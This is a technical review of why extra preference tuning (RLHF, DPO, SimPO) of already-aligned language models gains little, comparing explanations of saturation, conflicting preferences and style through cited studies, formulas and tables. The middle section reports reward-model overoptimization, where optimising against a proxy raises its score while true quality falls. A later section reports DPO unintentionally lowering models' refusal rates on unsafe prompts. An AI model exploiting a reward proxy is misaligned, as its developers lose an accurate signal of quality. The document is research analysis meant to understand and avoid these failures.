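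Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the initial reward variance to the power of minus one third, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result covers the true reward as well as the reward model's score. Even with an accurate reward model, the true reward therefore improves slowly if the policy's likely answers get nearly equal scores.

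To test this, the team used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true human preferences and trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against six weaker or altered reward models. One of these ranked every pair of answers exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. Pythia improved much more slowly when trained against it than against less accurate reward models whose scores were more spread out. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, though six reward models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely.

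The main weakness in inferring saturation from a plateau is that reward variance depends on both the model being trained and the reward model. Razin and colleagues also proved that a reward model can train one policy quickly and another arbitrarily slowly, even if both start with the same true average reward. In their construction, the reward model gives a high score to a single good answer. A policy that sometimes writes this answer learns quickly, while one that almost never writes it learns very slowly, although a different reward model would train it well.

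The team trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models, some of them already instruction-tuned, against four public reward models, and which reward model worked best depended on the model being trained. So a finished model that stops improving may have saturated only on the reward used to train it.

### A similar result for DPO

DPO doesn't use policy gradients, so these theorems don't apply to it directly. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for an equivalent using preference variance, which measures how much the probability that one answer beats another varies across pairs sampled from the model. It is near zero when every probability is close to 50% and high when some pairs have a clear winner. They show that the DPO gradient for each prompt has an upper limit proportional to the cube root of its preference variance.

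This theorem is weaker support for saturation than it seems. It uses probabilities calculated from the model's implicit reward, which is zero for every answer when a round begins. Preference variance and the theorem's limit are then also zero, but DPO's first update on consistently labelled pairs is not. A second version uses an outside reward model instead, but it adds error terms. One of these is the gap between the outside and implicit rewards, which can be large at the start of a round.

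The experiments are more convincing. Guo and colleagues used an outside reward model to estimate each prompt's preference variance, then trained models with DPO on different subsets of four preference datasets. Models trained on high-variance prompts scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard than those trained on random or low-variance prompts. With UltraFeedback's original labels, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance produced a better model than training on the full dataset.

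This suggests that a finished model's answers may still differ in quality on only a small share of the prompts in a large dataset. The average gain over the whole dataset could then be small even if the gain available on those prompts is large. Whether finished models give less varied answers is a separate empirical question.

### How far one reward model can take a model

The calculations so far treat the reward as correct. In practice, developers optimise against a reward model, a proxy trained on a limited number of comparisons, and its mistakes are another reason for gains to level off.

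Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to measure this carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

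They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed two simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

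The constants *a* and *b* differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, *a* describes how much gold reward the first steps away from the starting model add, and *b* describes how quickly the proxy's mistakes reduce that gain. The gold score rises, flattens and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising, a pattern known as overoptimization. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on samples of up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

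Reward variance also fits into these laws. For a small optimization strength *s*, the gain in reward is about *s* times the variance, and the KL divergence is about *s*² times half the variance. Combining the two gives a gain of about √2 times the standard deviation of the reward times *d*, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence. Reward therefore rises more slowly with *d* at first for a model whose answers differ less in reward.

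Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of three sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of β each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates first rose and then fell as the models moved away from their reference models. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these curves well with the win rate in place of the gold score, although a quadratic in *d* did about equally well. Runs that allowed the model to move far often peaked after a quarter of the data, and the smallest model deteriorated almost at once.

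These curves explain why training longer on the same preferences stops helping, but they don't show that the model has run out of better answers. What runs out is the proxy's ability to identify them. Gao and colleagues worked out what would happen if developers split the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds and trained a fresh reward model for each one:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

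If *a* and *b* stay constant from round to round, which the team didn't test, more rounds give a higher final score and every round contributes the same amount. A defender of saturation could reasonably reply that *a* falls as the model improves and its answers become more alike. Saturation would then depend on how varied the model's answers are, which can't be determined from the overoptimization curves alone.

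### The role of the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made the proxy better, but they found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence that training may spend, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

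The derivation treats tuning as a selection problem. Each answer has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction *p* of the answers are relevant to each prompt. The gain from tuning has two limits, and the smaller one applies. First, if a policy can move at most *K* from a reference that ignores the rewards, it can gain at most σ√(2K). Second, *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and give no information about the rest. The best of *n* draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 log n) above the average, so the comparisons can support a gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

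Both limits imply steeply diminishing returns. The first unit of KL divergence allows a gain of 1.41σ, the second adds 0.59σ and the third 0.45σ. Returns from more data diminish even faster. Going from 60,000 comparisons, about the size of UltraFeedback, to 120,000 raises √(log M) by only 3%. Increasing KL divergence beyond what the comparisons can support optimises noise.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, built up to 300,000 labelled pairs from them, and trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and used the proxy to pick the best answer or to reweight them all, as the exact solution would. The peak gold score followed √(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest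 proxy. A log M curve fitted almost as well for that proxy (0.990). The difference between the two fits was not statistically significant there, but it was for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

This experiment did not train the 4-billion-parameter model, so it shows how much ideal selection could improve the model's answers, and actual tuning might achieve less. Even so, the model was already a finished chat model, and its best achievable gold score was still rising at 300,000 comparisons, so its answers evidently still differed in ways that the 70-billion-parameter judge could reward. The law predicts slower gains for every model, and a finished model is at a particular disadvantage only if its σ is smaller.

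### Stronger models and longer runs

If good models have less to gain, larger models should benefit less from the same tuning. Gao and colleagues found this when they optimised GPT-3 models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less before its peak. Both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with about the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger model's smaller gain doesn't seem to come from worse overoptimisation. The result is consistent with saturation, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

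*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), a later study, covers a much wider range of model sizes. It applied reinforcement learning to SFT models from the GLM family, using reward models trained on both human preferences and the correctness of answers. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on maths, coding and science questions fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 points for one of about 200 billion. These models differed in size but had all been through SFT only, so the result supports the general idea that stronger models gain less, without showing that earlier preference tuning is the cause.

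The team also tracked the 9-billion-parameter model during a long training run on more than 200,000 prompts. Its scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench, a coding test, rose quickly at first and then barely changed, although its reward kept rising. One might conclude from the benchmarks alone that the model had learned all it could.

Other results in the same study count against this conclusion. When the reward model picked the best of several answers, scores rose considerably more than they did after reinforcement learning. The model could already write better answers than it usually gave, and the reward model could recognise many of them, but training did not make them typical. The choice of reward model also mattered. With four samples per prompt, the 9-billion-parameter reward model raised the average over five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3, and the 32-billion-parameter one raised it to 53.5.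 The second gain was 75% larger, so the model had not reached its limit with the weaker reward model. Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate rewards keep RLHF from scaling.

### When repeated DPO rounds level off

Repeated DPO comes closest to the two-answer example. The model writes new answers, a judge labels them, and the model becomes its own reference for the next round. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds on Llama 3.2 3B after SFT. The first round used human-labelled pairs from a helpfulness dataset, and in later rounds a 13-billion-parameter reward model scored the model's own answers. They randomly swapped the labels of 10% of the pairs to imitate noisy data. The model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1-nano reached 28.7% in the second round and dropped to 23.4% in the third.

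Saturation alone can explain a gain that shrinks to nothing, but not a loss of five points. Fu and Xue attribute the loss to errors that accumulate because wrong labels distort the model in one round and the distorted model becomes the reference for the next. Their remedy is a reference model that averages the parameters from all the rounds so far, with weights learned from the preference data. With this reference, the win rate kept improving and reached 38.8% in the third round. An unweighted average reached 31.6%.

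They also repeated the experiment with clean labels. The scores below are win rates against the original SFT model, so 50% means no improvement.

| Reference model and labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous round, 10% of labels swapped | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| Previous round, clean labels | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| Merged, 10% of labels swapped | 56.8 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| Merged, clean labels | 58.2 | 66.1 | 70.8 |

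Gains from preference tuning can shrink steadily even when substantial improvement is still possible. In one small model, ordinary DPO with clean labels raised the win rate by 8.2 points, then 3.8, then 1.9. The gains also roughly halved each time in log-odds, so the win-rate scale doesn't explain the slowdown. Yet the merged reference took the same starting model to 70.8% with the same prompts and reward model, so at least seven more points were available when ordinary DPO was gaining only about two.

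The choice of prompts can also produce a plateau. In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained two models on maths problems. GPT-4o supplied the reference answers for the first round, and in later rounds the model's own most common answer counted as correct. Mathstral 7B, which saw the same problems in every later round, scored 66.7, 67.8, 68.6 and 68.2 on MATH. Llama 3.1 8B got new problems each time and was still improving after six rounds, from 55.0 to 57.8. New problems may not fully explain the difference, because the runs used different models and problem sets, and Mathstral had failed to improve on the set that Llama used. Jiao and colleagues conclude from related coding experiments that a model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of prompts overfits and eventually stops learning.

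Further tuning can improve a model without new prompts. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with Zephyr 7B and the Llama 3 8B model that Meng and colleagues had produced from their SFT-only start, both already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. Chen's team had each model write new answers to prompts from the same dataset and ranked the answers by the model's own implicit reward, with a penalty for length because repeated rounds tend to make answers longer. They mixed in some of the original pairs to limit forgetting. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 9.4 points for the Llama model and 8.0 for Zephyr, without any new outside feedback.

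Both models meet the definition of already-aligned, yet both improved substantially on preferences they had supposedly learned. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that continuing DPO on a fixed dataset makes a model worse, while training on new answers from the updated model allows further progress. These results are consistent with saturation if the first round, which used other models' answers, stopped well short of the optimum. In that case, the number of rounds a model has been through is a poor guide to how much it can still improve.

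## The case that new preferences conflict with learned ones

An extra round of tuning may reward behavior that earlier tuning discouraged. For example, a developer might train a chat model to answer medical questions cautiously, and an outside group might then tune it on comparisons that reward direct answers. Some of the new training would undo the old, so the model would improve less than one without the earlier training. This could happen even if the new data were flawless and the model still had plenty of room to improve.

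### How two rewards combine

Let π₀ be a model after SFT and π₁ the same model after its developer's preference tuning, with reward r₁ and penalty strength β₁. If that tuning reached its exact solution, the prior reward is

$$\beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = r_1(x,y) - \beta_1 \log Z_1(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the gap in prior reward between two answers equals the gap in r₁. Now suppose a second round uses π₁ as its reference model, with a new reward r₂ and strength β₂. Its exact solution is

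$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{r_2(x,y)/\beta_2} \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y)}{\beta_1} + \frac{r_2(x,y)}{\beta_2}\right)$$

The two rewards add, each divided by its own β, and cancel where they disagree. For two answers A and B, with Δ₁ and Δ₂ for B's reward minus A's in each round, the log-odds of B are

$$\log \frac{\pi_2(B)}{\pi_2(A)} = \log \frac{\pi_0(B)}{\pi_0(A)} + \frac{\Delta_1}{\beta_1} + \frac{\Delta_2}{\beta_2}$$

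Suppose π₀ gives A and B equal probability, earlier tuning set the log-odds to 2 in favour of A, and the new data shift them by 1 towards B. B's probability rises from 0.12 to 0.27. The same shift would raise it from 0.50 to 0.73 in a model that had no preference between A and B.

| Earlier preference (log-odds of B) | Chance of B before | Chance of B after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly against B (−5) | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
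| Against B (−2) | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Neutral (0) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| For B (+2) | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

The tuned model still gives A most of the time, so a user might not notice any change. A push of 2 would only bring the model back to 50–50, where it was before any preference tuning.

The last row, the saturation case, has a smaller gain than an equally strong disagreement. Conflict can therefore explain a gain near zero only if the earlier preferences were strong. Strong preferences are quite possible for whole answers, since a difference of 7% per token over 300 tokens gives log-odds of about 20.

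Conflict and saturation also predict different gains over repeated rounds. Under conflict, if the new data push by 1 each round, B goes from 0.12 to 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, so the second gain is larger than the first. Under saturation, each gain is smaller than the last.

B can start at 0.12 because earlier tuning pushed against it, which is a true disagreement, or because π₀ rarely wrote answers like B. B rises to 0.27 in both cases, and only the prior reward distinguishes disagreement from unfamiliarity. Many studies compare a model's own answers with other models' answers, which mainly varies familiarity, so their results are easy to mistake for evidence of conflicting preferences.

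### Why DPO starts with equal weights

DPO starts an extra round with no information about which pairs conflict with the earlier tuning. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows by derivation that every pair starts with a weight of one half, whether or not the model already ranks it correctly.

The weights separate during training, but they depend on how far the model has moved from its starting point rather than on which answer is currently more likely. Suppose a finished model favours the rejected answer by log-odds of 20 and β is 0.1. By the time training has made the two answers equally likely, the gap in implicit reward is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the pair's weight has fallen from 0.50 to 0.12, so DPO has largely stopped training on the pair before the preferred answer becomes the more likely one. With β = 0.01, the weight at that point would still be 0.45.

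SimPO, the method that Meng and colleagues compared with DPO, has no reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

where |y| is the answer's length in tokens and γ is a margin that the chosen answer has to win by. Each pair's weight is σ(γ minus the current gap in score). With γ = 0.5, a pair that the model already ranks correctly by 2 starts with a weight of 0.18, while a pair that it ranks wrongly by 2 starts with 0.92. SimPO therefore concentrates on apparent conflicts from the first step. But a low score can also mean that the wording is unfamiliar, so the method doesn't isolate true disagreements. SimPO often beats DPO on finished models, though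 its correction for length could be the reason.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) keeps DPO's loss and adds a penalty that applies only when the policy gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. The penalty lowers the probability of the reference model's default answer, which is the one it produces by choosing the most likely token at each step. The penalty therefore targets the model's existing habit, which is the obstacle according to the conflict explanation.

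### How much of the old ranking survives

If existing preferences outlast new training, a model should often still rank a pair wrongly after DPO has pushed it in the right direction. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured this on an SFT-only Mistral 7B, using held-out UltraFeedback pairs. They recorded how often the implicit reward favoured the chosen answer and how often the model itself gave that answer the higher probability.

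| β | Implicit reward correct | Model's ranking correct | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 43.5% | 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.0 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.3 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.4 |

At β = 0.1, training moved the model towards the chosen answer in 72% of pairs, but the trained model ranked only half of all pairs correctly. So in at least 22% of pairs, training moved the model in the right direction but not far enough to reverse its original ranking.

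This confirms the arithmetic, but it isn't direct evidence that preferences conflict. The model had only been through SFT, so it had no earlier preference tuning for the new preferences to conflict with. Longer answers also tend to have lower total probabilities regardless of quality, so part of the original ranking reflected length. And the model with the most correct rankings was not the best at chat.

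Some evidence suggests that dispositions from earlier training persist. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances that models took on contested topics such as abortion. After SFT, three epochs of preference tuning on UltraFeedback or on HH-RLHF, an older dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, hardly changed those stances. This held for DPO, SimPO and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. One explanation is that the values learned earlier kept the new preferences from changing the models' stances. But general-purpose datasets may contain few pairs in which the two answers take opposite stances, in which case tuning on them would have had little effect on stances anyway.

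### Unfamiliar answers

At first sight, the Qwen2 7B result fits the conflict explanation well, because the finished model gained nothing from other models' answers while its SFT-only version improved. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a related pattern with stronger data. It compared pairs written by the model being trained with pairs written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model. The larger model's pairs gave SFT-only Mistral 7B a clearly better length-controlled win rate, but two finished models scored higher with their own pairs.

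| Model | Before DPO | After DPO on Qwen's answers | After DPO on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.6 | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 47.9 | 65.8 | 68.4 |

The same reward model, ArmoRM, scored the answers in both datasets and determined which were chosen and rejected. Both datasets therefore reflected the same preferences, so a conflict with earlier preferences can't easily explain the difference. Wang and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between Qwen's text and what the finished models would write. They measure the mismatch by comparing the probability a model gives each token with the probabilities it typically gives its own choices. The measure is around 1 for a model's own text, but for Qwen's answers it was 0.60 under Llama and 0.54 under Gemma.

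They also had each finished model continue from the first few tokens of a Qwen answer, usually fewer than ten. Gemma's hybrid answers scored almost as high with ArmoRM as Qwen's full answers, but were nearly as familiar to Gemma as its own (0.90 against 0.91). DPO on the hybrid answers raised Gemma's win rate to 71.9 and Llama's to 50.6, higher than with either of the other datasets. Familiar wording evidently made good answers easier to learn from.

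The effect of unfamiliar answers varied a lot. Gemma reached only 57.2 with answers from another large model, Athene-70B, but with another set of prompts, its scores with Qwen's answers and with its own differed by just 0.3 points. The smaller Gemma-2-2B-it did slightly better with Qwen's answers (50.7 against 50.4). Even the unfamiliar Qwen data raised Llama's win rate by 24 points, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't eliminate the gains.

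*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) better tests what tuning itself changes, because it follows one model through two rounds. The ranking model PairRM labelled both UltraFeedback's own answers and new answers from each model to the same prompts. The gains below are in length-controlled win rate.

| Starting model | Before DPO | Gain from the dataset's answers | Gain from its own answers |
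|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, SFT-only | 8.1 | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| The same model after a round on the dataset's answers | 20.8 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Before DPO, Zephyr gained more from the dataset's answers than from its own, but one round of DPO reversed this. The gain from the dataset's answers fell from 12.7 points to 3.0, while the model's own answers still brought 12.5. Someone who tried only the dataset's answers might have wrongly blamed the drop on saturation or conflict. PairRM supplied the labels throughout, so the second round didn't introduce opposing preferences, and the gain from the model's own answers shows that PairRM could still identify improvements.

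In a control experiment, Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written to the same prompts. The SFT-only model gained 5.4 points and the tuned one gained 8.6. Another model's text was therefore more useful after tuning, so unfamiliarity isn't the full explanation either. Sun and colleagues conclude that models need varied answers first and good ones later, but other researchers dispute this claim about data quality.

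The paper's practical test for choosing data follows from this view. PairRM compares the model's answers with the dataset's, and whichever side wins more often supplies the next round's pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 62% of these comparisons, while SFT-only Zephyr won 40% before its first round on the dataset and 66% after it. (The paper's printed formula gives the dataset's win rate, but only the model's win rate fits its decision rule.) The test made one wrong prediction for Zephyr, after a first round on its own answers. The test can favor a model's own answers over one dataset but not over another, so previous preference tuning alone doesn't determine which data will help.

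### The 3D-properties experiments

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, varied the sources of the chosen and rejected answers separately. They trained two Baichuan2 models, with 13 and 33 billion parameters, on maths problems. When the answers came from the model being trained, GPT-4 picked the best of eight attempts as the chosen answer and the worst as the rejected one. The outside chosen answers were the dataset's reference solutions, and the outside rejected answers came from Qwen1.5-7B, an older and weaker model. The table shows the percentage of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two sets of problems.

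| Source of chosen / rejected answers | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Own / own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Outside / own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Own / outside | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Outside / outside | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Only pairs generated by the model itself clearly improved both models. Rejected answers from outside sources hurt the 13B model most. The pattern was much weaker at 33B, where pairs taken entirely from outside sources came within a point of the best result. All four datasets were meant to reward better mathematics, so these results also reflect where the text came from, not opposing preferences.

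The "3D" stands for three effects that Yan and colleagues derive from DPO's loss: a drastic drop in the rejected answer's probability, degradation into merely suppressing rejected answers, and dispersion of probability to answers outside the dataset. With π⁺ and π⁻ for the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, the slopes of the loss satisfy

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi^-} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

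If the chosen answer is 100 times as probable as the rejected one, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected answer's probability as to the same change in the chosen answer's. The imbalance grows as training suppresses the rejected answer. An answer from another model often starts with a very low probability, so on this account the imbalance causes trouble sooner.

They illustrated the process with a small network that chose among ten possible responses to each of four prompts. Responses representing the model's own text started at a probability of 0.12, and those representing outside text started at 0.02. When both responses in a pair started at 0.12, the best response rose to about 0.6. With long enough training, the chosen responses lost probability again, and responses that appeared in no pair gained it.

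*Rethinking DPO* (2025) similarly argues that the curve of the logarithm lets the rejected answer dominate training. Both arguments depend on measuring change in raw probability. DPO's loss has equal and opposite slopes with respect to the two answers' log-probabilities, so the formula alone can't show that the rejected answer will dominate. The effect on the chosen answer depends on how the network's parameters link one answer to another.

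### When DPO weakens the preferred answer

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) examines that link by studying likelihood displacement, in which DPO widens the probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers while making the chosen answer less likely. The lost probability shifts to other answers, which is harmless if they are equally good, but it can also shift to answers with the opposite meaning.

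Their simplest experiment trained a model on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell during training from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more likely. The network represents "No" and "Never" with similar internal vectors, so lowering the probability of "Never" also lowers that of "No". The difference between the two vectors can point towards a quite different word, such as "Yes".

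For longer answers, they derived a score that predicts which pairs cause the problem. If S⁺ is the sum of the network's internal vectors over the chosen answer and S⁻ the sum over the rejected answer, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \|S^+\|^2$$

A higher CHES score means the network represents the two answers more similarly. On subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the chosen answers' probability always fell more at higher CHES percentiles. Training on the pairs with the lowest scores made the chosen answers more likely, as intended.

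Displacement is a particular danger for already-aligned models. Razin and colleagues generated two responses to each unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, then used DPO to train the models to refuse. The models were already fairly safe, so for over 70% of prompts both responses were refusals, and the researchers used PairRM to choose the preferred one. The training instead lowered Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

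Conflict alone does not easily explain this result, because the extra round did serious harm even though the new preferences agreed with the old ones and the models had written both answers themselves. A finished model's loss of safety or skill after DPO therefore does not by itself show that the preferences were incompatible, since the loss can occur just because the two answers are similar.

Choosing more distinct pairs prevented the damage. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, refusal rates rose. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the chosen answer, also stopped refusal rates from falling but raised them less. Yan and colleagues penalized rejected answers less by giving them a smaller β than chosen ones. Shrinking that β helped at first on a poem-writing task, but shrinking it further brought no consistent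 benefit.

### Changing the constraint or the reference

A developer who suspects a true conflict can simply lower β₂ in the formula. In the two-answer example, cutting β₂ from 1 to 0.5 doubles the push toward B and makes B as likely as A. Cutting it to 0.25 raises B's probability to 0.88.

Liu and colleagues found that lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 helped Mistral, but at 0.005 its chat score dropped, and another SFT-only model, Tulu 2 7B, degenerated completely. A small β allows extreme changes in the probabilities of individual tokens. The token that ends an answer was among the most suppressed, which made answers longer. It is also unclear whether finished models benefit from a smaller β. Meng and colleagues found that a large β worked better for Llama-3-Instruct, which is the opposite of what one would expect if staying close to the old preferences were the main obstacle.

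The choice of reference offers a more targeted remedy. DPO's exact solution starts from the reference model's distribution, wherever the policy itself begins. If a developer trains the finished model π₁ but uses its predecessor π₀ as the reference, the earlier reward r₁ drops out of the solution:

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r_2(x,y)/\beta_2}$$

This also means the pairs no longer start with equal weights. With β₂ = 1, a pair that earlier tuning opposed by log-odds of 2 starts with a weight of 0.88, and one that it favoured by 2 starts with 0.12. But the exact solution discards all earlier preferences, including good ones that the new data don't cover, such as refusing dangerous requests.

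Liu and colleagues tested a different swap, using stronger outside models as references for the two SFT-only models. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, Mistral's best length-controlled win rate was 20.3, compared with 16.3 when it served as its own reference. That is close to the reference's own score of 20.6, as one might expect if the trained model adopts the reference's preferences. The same reference reduced Tulu 2 from 8.5 to 7.9, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct raised it to 11.2, slightly above the 10.5 Tulu 2 reached as its own reference. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference must be similar enough to the model in training, for instance by sharing its base model. An earlier checkpoint of the same model should meet that condition, but they didn't test one as the reference for a finished model.

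### Selecting pairs by the implicit reward gap

Instead of changing the loss, a developer can leave out pairs that have little to teach. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, compare how strongly an outside reward model separates two answers with how strongly the language model already does:

$$M_{AP} = |\Delta r| - |\Delta \hat r_\theta|$$

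Here Δr is the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, and Δr̂_θ is the same gap in the language model's implicit reward. A high M_AP means that the two answers differ clearly in the reward model's scores but not in the language model's implicit reward. DPO's implicit reward is zero before training, so Huang and colleagues use SimPO's score for the second term. They selected the top 40% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, about 24,000 each, and trained mainly with SimPO. Compared with a random 40%, their selection improved length-controlled win rates by 2.5 and 6.2 points and Arena-Hard scores by 4.7 and 7.1 points.

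The absolute values in M_AP remove many of the pairs that the conflict explanation is about. Without them, the highest scores would go to pairs that the reward model and the language model rank in strongly opposite ways. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, while the language model scored the right one 5.5 higher. The signed difference is 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, but M_AP is only 0.7. When GPT-4 rechecked the top 10% of pairs under each measure, its judgements matched the reward model's notably more often on the pairs that M_AP selected. Some apparent conflicts are therefore labelling mistakes that a finished model should resist.

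Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, also look for pairs that a model doesn't separate well, but they keep the sign of the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' implicit rewards. They rank pairs from the lowest gap up, so pairs that contradict the model come first. They calculate the gap from a Llama 3 model that has been through several rounds of DPO and its SFT checkpoint, without an outside reward model. This gives a true prior reward in the sense defined above.

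They then trained a different model, the SFT-only version of Tulu 3 8B. This table gives its length-controlled win rates after DPO. Its win rate before DPO was 2.6.

| Dataset | Selected 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The selected pairs beat a random sample by about one point on all four datasets. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the larger gradients of pairs with small gaps. They assume that gaps are not negative, although their ranking favours negative ones. Their explanation also applies to the model that supplied the gaps, whereas Tulu 3 was its own reference at the start of training, so each pair began with the same weight of one half.

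Both teams consider pairs with a wide gap in the expected direction to be of little use for training, which supports saturation as much as conflict. They disagree about contradicted pairs, which Huang and colleagues mostly exclude and Qi and colleagues prioritise. Their results don't settle the question, because only Huang's team trained finished models. The model that Qi's team trained had no earlier preference tuning for the selected pairs to contradict.

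A prior reward can also mispredict which answers a model's earlier tuning would favour on new material. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same preferences. The two were about equally accurate on data similar to the training set, but on unfamiliar prompts or answers the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less in the worst case. Some of the conflict that an implicit reward gap appears to show may therefore be error in the reward, especially when other models wrote the answers.

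## The case that the remaining gains are mostly style

In one run on Llama-3-Instruct, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 14 points and lowered the GSM8K maths score by 19. The style explanation fits this pattern better than saturation or conflict, which explain why an extra round of tuning might achieve little but don't easily explain results like these. A finished model already answers most benchmark prompts acceptably, so two of its answers seldom differ in correctness, and a judge who has to pick one will often decide on length, formatting or tone. Extra tuning then mostly teaches the model to present its answers the way the judge likes.

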